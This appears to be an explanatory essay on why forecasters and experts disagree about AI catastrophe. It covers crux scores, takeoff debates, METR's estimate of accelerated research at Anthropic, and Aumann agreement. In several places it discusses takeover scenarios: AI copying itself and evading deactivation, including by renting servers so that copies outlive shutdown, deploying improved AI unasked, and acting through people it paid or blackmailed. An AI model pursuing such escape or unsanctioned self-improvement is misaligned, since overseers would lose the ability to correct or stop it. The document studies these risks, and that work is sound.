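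The calculation of how far the question would shrink their gap starts with their odds on C, 0.176 and 0.460. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability p of 22.2%. The gap, D(0.229, 0.002), is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 after a "yes" and fall to 0.401 after a "no".

VOD = 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) ≈ 0.026

Rosenberg and colleagues give this as 5.35% of the gap, which they calculate would reduce the present difference from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Averaging the differences directly gives a slightly smaller reduction, to about 21.7.

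After a "yes", Blake and Yael would be further apart, by 30.3 points. The question counts as convergent because both think a "no" is more likely, and a "no" would make Yael less worried. Yael's estimate should fall to about 21.1% on average if Blake's probabilities are used, and Blake's should rise from 0.20% to 0.204% if Yael's are used. Nearly all the expected convergence therefore comes from Yael's estimate falling after a "no".

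### Which questions scored best

Pairing each sceptic with each member of the concerned group gives 121 pairs. The question about copying and deactivation, counting its short and long versions together, was the best convergent crux for 49 pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven. But answering the question about copying and deactivation would close only about a twentieth of the median pair's gap.

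The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave that answer only a 1% chance. Whatever the question, someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, so a confident sceptic cannot expect to learn much from the answer.

For each camp, the question with a 2030 deadline that had the highest value of information was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and it scored 1.15% of the maximum. The concerned group's question, which scored 2.43%, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, would say that their estimates had halved. These questions are poor guides to the cause of the disagreement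 because they don't specify what would change those people's minds.

The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent. In the median pair, a concerned participant called Riley would lower a 30% risk estimate to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not move. Riley thought the change of mind 20% likely, and Claire thought it 1% likely. The scoring uses a compromise below 5%, so it gives most weight to the case in which Riley becomes more worried and the gap widens. If it used Riley's probabilities instead, the expected gap would stay the same.

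Each participant also had a personal best question, which could differ from the best question for their camp. Its median value was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the sceptics. The organisers did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so nobody can add up the shares to find how much of the gap all the questions together would close. The events are probably also related, since an AI that can copy itself and avoid deactivation would be more likely to write better AI as well.

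### Self-improvement, speed and takeover

Only a few of the questions bear on the premises of the fast takeover argument. The table gives each camp's median answers, with the concerned group first. The last column is the share of the gap that the answer would close for the median pair, and a minus sign means the gap would grow. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

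| Event | Probability | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes and deploys better AI unasked | 10%, 2% | 30%, 0.21% | 1.58% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.30% | 1.43% |
| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43%, 2% | 26%, 0.50% | −5.34% |
| AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid deactivation | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1.00% | 5.35% |
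| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.20% | 2.01% |

The event in the first row comes closest to recursive self-improvement, though it also requires the AI to disobey by deploying its improved software without asking permission. All but one of the participants thought this would be a bad sign, and the other would not have changed their estimate. Even if it happened, the two camps would still be about 30 points apart, so whether AI starts to improve AI was not what divided most of them. One exception was a concerned participant called Pascal, who thought the event 75% likely. Pascal's estimate would fall from 9% to 6% if it did not happen, which would close 21.7% of the gap with a sceptic called Ash.

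The question about computing comes closest to testing for sudden progress. Participants tended to treat a hundredfold saving in computing in a month as a sign that AI was improving itself. But Christiano had found a gain of about that size in the 2017 paper by a small human team that introduced transformers. Another idea like that might make the answer "yes" without any self-improvement.

Christiano had defined takeoff by world output, and the two camps' forecasts for it did not overlap. The concerned group put the probability of a year with output growth above 15% by 2070 at between 15% and 75%, and the sceptics put it at between 0.1% and 11.2%. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, so they could see Christiano's slow takeoff begin and still draw opposite conclusions. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely,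 eight thought less likely, and four expected no difference. Some thought that an AI useful enough to transform the economy must be fairly controllable, while others took its usefulness as a sign of danger to come.

None of the study's questions was about whether one project would pull far ahead of its rivals, the issue of locality that Hanson had called the sticking point in 2008. The remaining questions included war between major powers, regulation, public opinion and progress in alignment research. The war question was one of the most informative for the concerned group, whose median estimate would rise to 40% if two major powers were at war for a year.

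Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either camp. They included whether the United States economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, and whether AI would write popular apps and published review articles by itself.

### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over a longer period: human extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below four out of ten.

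| When one of these first happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median. Over the whole period, the camps gave 40% and 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

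The camps look closer here because the forecasts include milder disasters and cover a longer period. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including milder disasters reduced the ratio to less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3. Most of the relative agreement therefore came from including milder disasters, although this widened the gap in percentage points from about 20 to 27. Extending the period then narrowed the gap to 10.

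The concerned group and the sceptics remained far apart on the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 12% and 0.02%, respectively.

The long-range answers also give the study's clearest evidence of disagreement about takeoff. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics were therefore confident of powerful AI by 2100 but expected it to take at least another 350 years to displace humans.

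The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a delay. A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. Societies might also decide not to use the AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance, and the median member of the concerned group gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that an AI could act through people it paid or blackmailed, and that once it matched human researchers it would quickly speed up further AI research.

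A concerned participant called Stella listed an argument similar to Hanson's among the sceptics' best. Stella wrote that most stories of extinction require one AI to be much smarter than every other agent, not just smarter than people. If progress is smooth, many AIs will have similar abilities but different interests, and they may have reason to uphold existing institutions. This argument makes the speed and locality of takeoff very important, but these questions came up in the study only in comments like Stella's.

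### Objections to the questions

The definition of existential catastrophe leaves out some of what people fear from a takeover. If an AI seized permanent control but kept a few million people alive in reasonable comfort, the answer to the main question could still be "no". One member of the concerned group lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to this kind of future, which they tentatively put at 10%. The reduction does not show whether they thought a takeover had become less likely. The guide to the published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, describes the main question as one about human extinction, which is narrower than the definition participants received.

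Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The concerned group put it at 32% and the sceptics at 1%, so the gap between them does not depend on whether a few people survive. The question did not cover takeovers in which few people die, so the gap could still depend on those.

Some readers were unsure what the best crux required. An AI might avoid deactivation by renting servers from several companies, so that its other copies keep running when one is shut down, which would be much easier than breaking into guarded data centres. A sceptic called James objected that an AI might have all three abilities "only barely" and need not harm anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that worried people may picture a frightening version of an event while sceptics picture a harmless one, and that better wording would reduce this problem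 but not remove it.

People may also be bad at predicting how they would change their minds. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it did was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so they went from expecting the disasters to raise their estimate to expecting them to lower it. Several of them expected new policies to make little difference, yet three lowered their estimates during the project because of policy or public concern. This is a serious weakness, because the scores depend entirely on such predictions.

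A more general objection is that a single probability hides how much a person does not know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Suppose you know that one side has a star, and three more might have one. One in six is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but so is four in six if they ask whether a star could come up. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than chance in AI risk, and recommends methods that report the two kinds of answer separately.

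In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them, and that he wanted to make those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to ask for numbers, but it does not show that the people who answered 0.12% and 20% meant the same kind of thing by them. Many participants also stressed how little confidence they had in their numbers.

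### Objections to the participants

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians of 0.12% and 20% do not measure what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. Rosenberg and colleagues were studying the reasons for disagreement, and extreme groups are useful for that.

Even so, the organisers recruited sceptics whose estimates were still below 1% in a tournament designed to persuade them. This excluded anyone the tournament had moved above that level. The small shift in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of how sceptics in general respond to argument than the same shift would be among people hearing the case for the first time.

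Most sceptics were professional-standard forecasters and most of the concerned group worked on AI safety or close to it, so the study cannot separate the effects of people's views from those of their training. The organisers reply that several members of the concerned group also had strong records on short-term questions. However, in a discussion headed *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts had so far agreed fairly closely on the risks AI poses to biological and computer security.

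Each camp had only eleven people, so chance could decide much of the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the same participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise, though the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws.

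### How the near-term forecasts have turned out

The tournament's superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts had expected this in 2030. An AI did so in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred.

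This is a reason to trust the sceptics less about when powerful AI will arrive. But those who took part in 2023 had said that such results would hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and the same if AI solved one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Problems.

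Aaronson noted that AI had solved Millennium Problems by September 2026. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and the median member of the concerned group had given it 10%. Under the question's terms, a panel must confirm that an AI supplied the key steps. If the panel confirms this, the sceptics will have forecast better on this question by one bit of evidence, although both groups spent only ten minutes on it.

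Most of the other 2023 questions stay open until 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answers to show which camp forecasts AI better over several years, but they do not settle how much people should then trust that camp's estimate for 2100.

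## Exchanges since 2024, as AI began to speed up AI research

In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. Hanson put the chance of doom from AI below 1%, and Shapira put it at about 50%. Hanson had given the same figure in 2008 for a narrower risk, that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. The 2008 estimate left out the danger from AIs as a group, so his 2024 estimate was a stronger claim that AI was unlikely to cause doom.

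Shapira reviewed the debate in Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024) and thought he and Hanson had isolated their cruxes. Most of the topics he covered date from 2008 or 2011: optimization power versus innovation, how gains spread through an economy, how much room there is above human intelligence, what culture contributes to human intelligence, and whether law could restrain AIs. Brain emulations, which were central to Hanson's 2008 forecast, are not among Shapira's headings. Shapira also discussed a "conjunction argument", that doom is unlikely because so many things must all happen first.

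If someone gives each of the six premises of the fast takeover argument the same probability, that probability must be about 89% to reach Shapira's 50%, while 46% leads to 1%. These figures are only illustrations, since doom could also come about in other ways, but they show why Shapira would treat Hanson's method of prediction as a crux in its own right.

### A search for near-term disagreement

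Two works published in April 2025 introduced new opposing positions to the debate. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET. They spent two days looking for near-term points on which the participants strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and the three *AI 2027* authors, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

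The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do almost everything the best humans can, including learning on the job, but faster and cheaper. Before that point, both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology. If AI automated one part of AI research, some other part would hold the process up, so "total research progress will accelerate, but not dramatically so". They thought AI might outscore the best humans on all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029. They agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

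The two sides disagreed about how anyone would reach strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would do so by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought no laboratory could build it alone, because an AI must learn from the real world, and that is slow. In their view, an AI that improves its own design cannot remove bottlenecks outside that design. They added that achieving recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that their whole thesis was wrong. After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky had asked people on Hanson's side to write down an assumption very like theirs and to watch for signs that it was false.

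Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had meanwhile moved closer to their opponents on when strong AGI would arrive. Their median forecasts were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the joint statement. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, and did not credit the discussions.

One of the shared predictions already looks doubtful. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029, but Aaronson noted that by September 2026 AI had solved Millennium Problems in mathematics. If that counts as science, both sides were wrong, and the result doesn't favor either.

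### Four pictures of automated research

In the same month, and perhaps at the same workshop, CSET brought together researchers from AI companies, government and universities to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that the participants often talked past each other because they had different models in mind, four of which the paper describes.

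In the explosion model, AI takes over a growing share of the research and raises productivity by 20% at first, later tenfold, then a hundredfold. Each gain helps remove the next obstacle. The fizzle model starts the same way, but further improvements become so hard to find that AI's ability levels off, even though AI is doing most of the research. A third model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. In this model, the parts of the research that AI cannot do limit the overall pace. In the expanding pie model, researchers keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people stay central even if progress is very fast.

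Amdahl's law makes it possible to see how close the first and third models are. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can do 90% of the work in AI research, even an infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times as fast. A hundredfold speedup requires AI to do at least 99% of the work, and a thousandfold speedup requires at least 99.9%. Someone who expects an explosion and someone who expects a bottleneck could therefore agree that AI can do 90% of the work and disagree only about the remaining 10%.

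Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away unexpected results. In 2025 AI was poor at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could call that a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks may mean that AI will soon do the rest, or that it has been doing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

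The participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research could do much else. Some thought it obviously could. Others thought it would need expensive data and slow trial and error in each new field, such as manufacturing or medicine. This disagreement bears on the premise that greater ability brings a decisive strategic advantage. If the second group is right, large effects outside a company would lag behind automation inside it, and governments could use that time to respond.

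### The doubled pace at Anthropic

In 2026 METR got much better evidence from inside one company, when its staff worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on models, computing and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

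The main public measurement is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

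Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report covers tasks with clear answers, so it is also uncertain how far the doubling extends to messier work.

Part of the acceleration has a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have made that advance without much help from AI. METR allowed for such an explanation, since it thought other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

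METR's estimate looks like the first step of the scenario Christiano described in 2021, in which AI doubles the productivity of AI research and each later doubling comes sooner. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, but he also told Tallinn that AI might improve for months or a couple of years before it could take itself to superintelligence, so he could accept a doubled pace without changing his view. The estimate is harder to reconcile with the 2025 joint statement, in which both sides expected no dramatic acceleration before strong AGI. Anthropic's safety policy describes a doubling in almost the same words, as "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

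Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's findings that the company had already met it. Cotra now works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. METR thought the company might have been late to notice. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

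### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. A model's ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how efficiently the training uses that computing. Researchers mostly work on efficiency. Suppose computing normally supplies a share a of progress and continues to grow at its old rate. For total progress to double, efficiency must improve m times as fast as before, where

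a + (1 − a)m = 2

If a is a third, m is 2.5, and if a is a half, m is 3. This matches Cotra's range of roughly 2.5 to 3. She widened it to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole doubling.

To find these improvements, researchers need their own labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally. In the standard economic formula she used, progress then rises with the square root of labour when experiments stay fixed, so labour must rise by a factor of m², which is between four and nine. Since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settled on a very uncertain figure of about tenfold. Staff at Anthropic had informally reported about twelvefold. Such reports can mislead, and Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools made some programmers slower.

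The square-root rule assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Here is a more general rule, in which L is the speed-up in labour and r measures how hard it is to replace experiments with thought:

m = (½L^(−r) + ½)^(−1/r)

As r approaches zero, this becomes Cotra's rule.

| Value of r | Labour needed for m = 2.5 | Labour needed for m = 3 | Highest possible m |
|---|---|---|---|
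| 0 (Cotra's rule) | 6.3 times | 9 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 14 times | 42 times | 4 |
| 1 | impossible | impossible | 2 |

If r were 1, AI labour alone could not have produced the acceleration that Cotra infers. So either experiments are easier to replace than r = 1 implies, or Anthropic also devoted more computing to experiments or learned more from each one. If r is 0.5, the present acceleration is possible, but without more chips efficiency can never improve more than four times as fast as before.

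In 2013 Yudkowsky had already noted that an AI would get quick returns from rewriting its code and slow ones from building a chip factory. A single project can rewrite code in secret, but if it also needs chips, it depends on suppliers, and rivals may notice its purchases. The value of r therefore affects both how fast an AI could improve and how far the improvement would be confined to one project. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic redacted.

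Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working from a rise in the amount of code they produced, and said that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. One reply made the strictest version of the bottleneck argument: if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, then even instant code can at most double their output.

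Cotra's headline conclusion is that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the pace of progress has already doubled, and doubles again with every "old year" of progress, meaning as much as the earlier pace would have brought in a year. The next old year takes six months, the one after that three, and the infinite series adds up to twelve months. If the pace doubles only once every two old years, the total is twenty-four months. But if each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, the pace doubles every six months indefinitely and never becomes infinite. These cases differ in how the pace will change, so a single estimate of the current pace cannot distinguish between them.

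### What OpenAI's agents could finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 18 November, two weeks after METR's assessment. In October the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI said people were still central to AI development.

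A gradualist would have predicted roughly this pattern of steady gains and large gaps. If the odds of success keep rising at the same rate, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Their chance of completing ten in a row would then be about 42%, or higher if they can find and correct their own errors. Toner and colleagues thought that a high degree of automation would require AI to complete tasks that take people several months.

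The gaps need not change the mind of someone who expects a local takeover. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that AI might do many useful things by shallow methods before it acquired the general ability that mattered. On that view, a success rate of 46% could be a poor guide to what the next model will do. The figures are therefore weak evidence against him, but he also cannot cite their rise as evidence in his favour.

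These figures are in some tension with Cotra's tenfold estimate. Under Amdahl's law, AI must take over at least 90% of a fixed body of work to make it ten times as fast, and OpenAI's agents did far less than that on their own. But the two estimates concern different companies, and an agent can help people a great deal without completing a task. The law also does not cover the experiments people can now run that nobody would have bothered with before.

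In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used the new data to dispute the forecasts. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. Naam compared extrapolations of that measure, at an 80% success rate, with OpenAI's and Google's records of real research. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those of OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long as those of Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by factors of 111 and 114, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

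This is a strong objection to using benchmarks to predict when AI will automate research, but a weaker one to the idea of an explosion. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every four months, they would reach the forecast level about twenty months late. Naam's finding that the gap is widening matters more, because it suggests that practical ability may not follow the same curve, although four months is a short period to judge from.

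Narayanan had made a related point in September about a chart of how much of its work Anthropic had automated. He distinguished delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and said that none of them implies the next. He noted that programmers already had AI that could write nearly all their code, and that this had moderately increased what they shipped. He expected people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task. He also warned that a field can slow down even as each of its researchers becomes more productive, partly because using similar AI leads them to similar ideas.

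METR's assessment bears on one of these steps, as evidence that automation at Anthropic has led to faster progress, at least on well-specified tasks. It remains open whether faster progress will lead to self-improvement without people, and whether that will lead to an explosion. Mowshowitz quotes a much bolder reading by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

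The *AI 2027* team and its critics had argued over a similar measure before METR's report. A critic wrote in the newsletter Second Thoughts that, by the team's own account, events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but AI was speeding up its own development by only 17% as much as predicted. The critic considered the second figure the most important part of the forecast. A member of the team replied that nobody can observe it directly, and that most of the shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that a doubled pace was several months ahead of the scenario. For people who accept METR's estimate, this measure had gone from the strongest evidence against the forecast to the strongest evidence for it.

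### How close the rivals are

Hanson expected many developers to stay close together because useful ideas leak. Yudkowsky expected a few leading groups, one of which might suddenly get far ahead. So far the leading companies have stayed close. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, estimates that engineering has sped up about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Naam's comparisons with *AI 2027* give nearly the same ratio for OpenAI and Google.

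Commercial positions have changed quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and by the spring Anthropic had caught up. If both kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would have about three-quarters of their combined revenue a year later, though Todd asked whether that could happen. He also thought that fierce competition from open models, which anyone can download and run, was holding prices down. In late 2026, the best open models were still some months behind the leading public ones.

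It is less clear whether Anthropic is pulling ahead in ability. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than its rivals, as a believer in local takeover would predict. But METR offered two other explanations, either of which a gradualist could accept: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

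The small gaps between rivals in 2026 are also only limited evidence about a later stage, because a lead of the same length represents more progress when progress is faster. If progress became ten times faster, a rival six months behind would have to make up five years of progress at the old pace.

Secrecy is increasing too. Anthropic said it had redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's report. This implies that the company has something worth hiding and that rivals could use it if it leaked, which supports Yudkowsky's view that companies would share little and Hanson's view that their insights would transfer easily. Toner and colleagues expected faster research to widen the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. In the joint statement, both sides of the *AI 2027* debate had agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous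 and possibly catastrophic.

### Who changed their estimates

Several forecasters revised their views. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, because AI had become much better at very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had taken part in the CSET workshop, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz said he changed his view only a little because he had already expected much of what METR found.

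In November 2026, Christiano gave three days of talks and was interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thought progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and that developers should pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

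A takeover that soon would follow a fast takeoff by Christiano's own 2018 definition, because the world economy has grown far more slowly than the 19% a year that a slow takeoff requires. His account of how AI research would speed up has held up well, but his expectation that the economy would change first has not. If his warning proves right, Yudkowsky will have been right about the economy, since he predicted in 2021 that output would stay near its trend until AI took over.

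Others resisted these conclusions. In September, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case on self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The same month, Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, acknowledged that a few companies were using thousands of agents at once, but thought the culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplified every fear about them. He quoted Ngo, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2021, who expected people planning for an intelligence explosion within a few years to be "directionally correct" unless there was a long pause.

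## Why the estimates moved so little

Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI at under 1% in 2008, and in 2024 he gave the same figure for doom of any kind. The forecasters and experts who argued about AI risk in 2022 and 2023 also finished with estimates close to their original ones. Several people raised their estimates in 2026, but they mostly cited progress in AI, and few credited anything an opponent had said.

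Whether such small changes count as a failure depends on how much the arguments should have changed people's estimates. Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem suggests that the estimates should have changed a lot.

### What ideal reasoners would do

Robert Aumann's agreement theorem is one of the ideas behind the double crux technique. Under the theorem, ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities must agree once their estimates are common knowledge. Aaronson (2015) discussed the common knowledge condition with high-school students in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*.

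The theorem works because an estimate is itself evidence. In "The Mechanics of Disagreement", a post from the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gives an 80% probability that a fair coin came up heads. If the AI reasons correctly, it must have evidence that favours heads by 4:1, and anyone who trusts it can use that evidence without seeing it. Two ideal reasoners could take turns announcing their estimates, learning a little about each other's evidence each time, until they agreed. Davis, in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, points out that ordinary argument looks bizarre by comparison, since honest people are all reporting on the same reality.

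Yudkowsky's post is mainly about people who do not fully trust each other's reasoning. Suppose A and B start from even odds on the coin, and each has evidence the other lacks. A counts A's evidence as 4:1 in favour of heads, but B counts it as only 2:1. B then adds B's own evidence and announces a 25% probability of heads, or odds of 1:3. B's evidence must therefore be 1:6, because 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. If A accepts B's evidence in full, A's odds become 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, or 40%, while B stays at 25%.

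A and B have now taken into account everything either of them knows about the coin, and they are still 15 points apart because B gives A's evidence half the weight A gives it. To get closer, they would have to discuss how well A judges evidence and how well B judges A. Yudkowsky thought such arguments trail off "into psychoanalysis and noise".

He listed three reasons people might give for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly wrong, the other person is clearly ignoring theirs, or the other person is clearly overconfident in their own judgement. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists.

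Hanson replied that the list needed another condition. Suppose B knows that A keeps disagreeing only when B is clearly at fault in one of these ways. B should then infer from A's persistence that B is at fault, and give way. If B does not, B must not believe that A is so careful. So A has to explain why B is wrong about A as well as about the coin.

Hanson had thought about disagreement for years and had written a paper with the economist Tyler Cowen on whether disagreements are honest. Yet neither he nor Yudkowsky reported changing a probability estimate because an intelligent, well-informed friend disagreed. Aumann's agreement theorem does not imply that they were irrational, because it assumes that both people start with the same priors, and Hanson and Yudkowsky may have differed from the start about what counts as evidence.

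### Separate cruxes

Perhaps the estimates changed so little because nobody found a claim that mattered to both sides. At the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson said the disagreement was about locality, while Yudkowsky said it was about Hanson's way of thinking about minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a similar split in the 2023 study. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's estimates were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. Answering one group's questions would often have left the other group's estimates unchanged.

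Some opponents did find a shared crux. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted Cotra's question about how long the first AI able to take off by itself would need to do so. The 2023 study also found a question that mattered to many people in both camps, but estimated that the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

Two people can share a perfect double crux, a single question whose answer would bring them much closer, and still be far apart until somebody answers it. In 2008 nobody could find out whether one AI project would get far ahead of its rivals, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could have agreed completely that locality was the crux and still had no reason to change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, since they would already disagree less if they had one, but this does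 not follow when the question has yet to be answered.

### Models that agree until late

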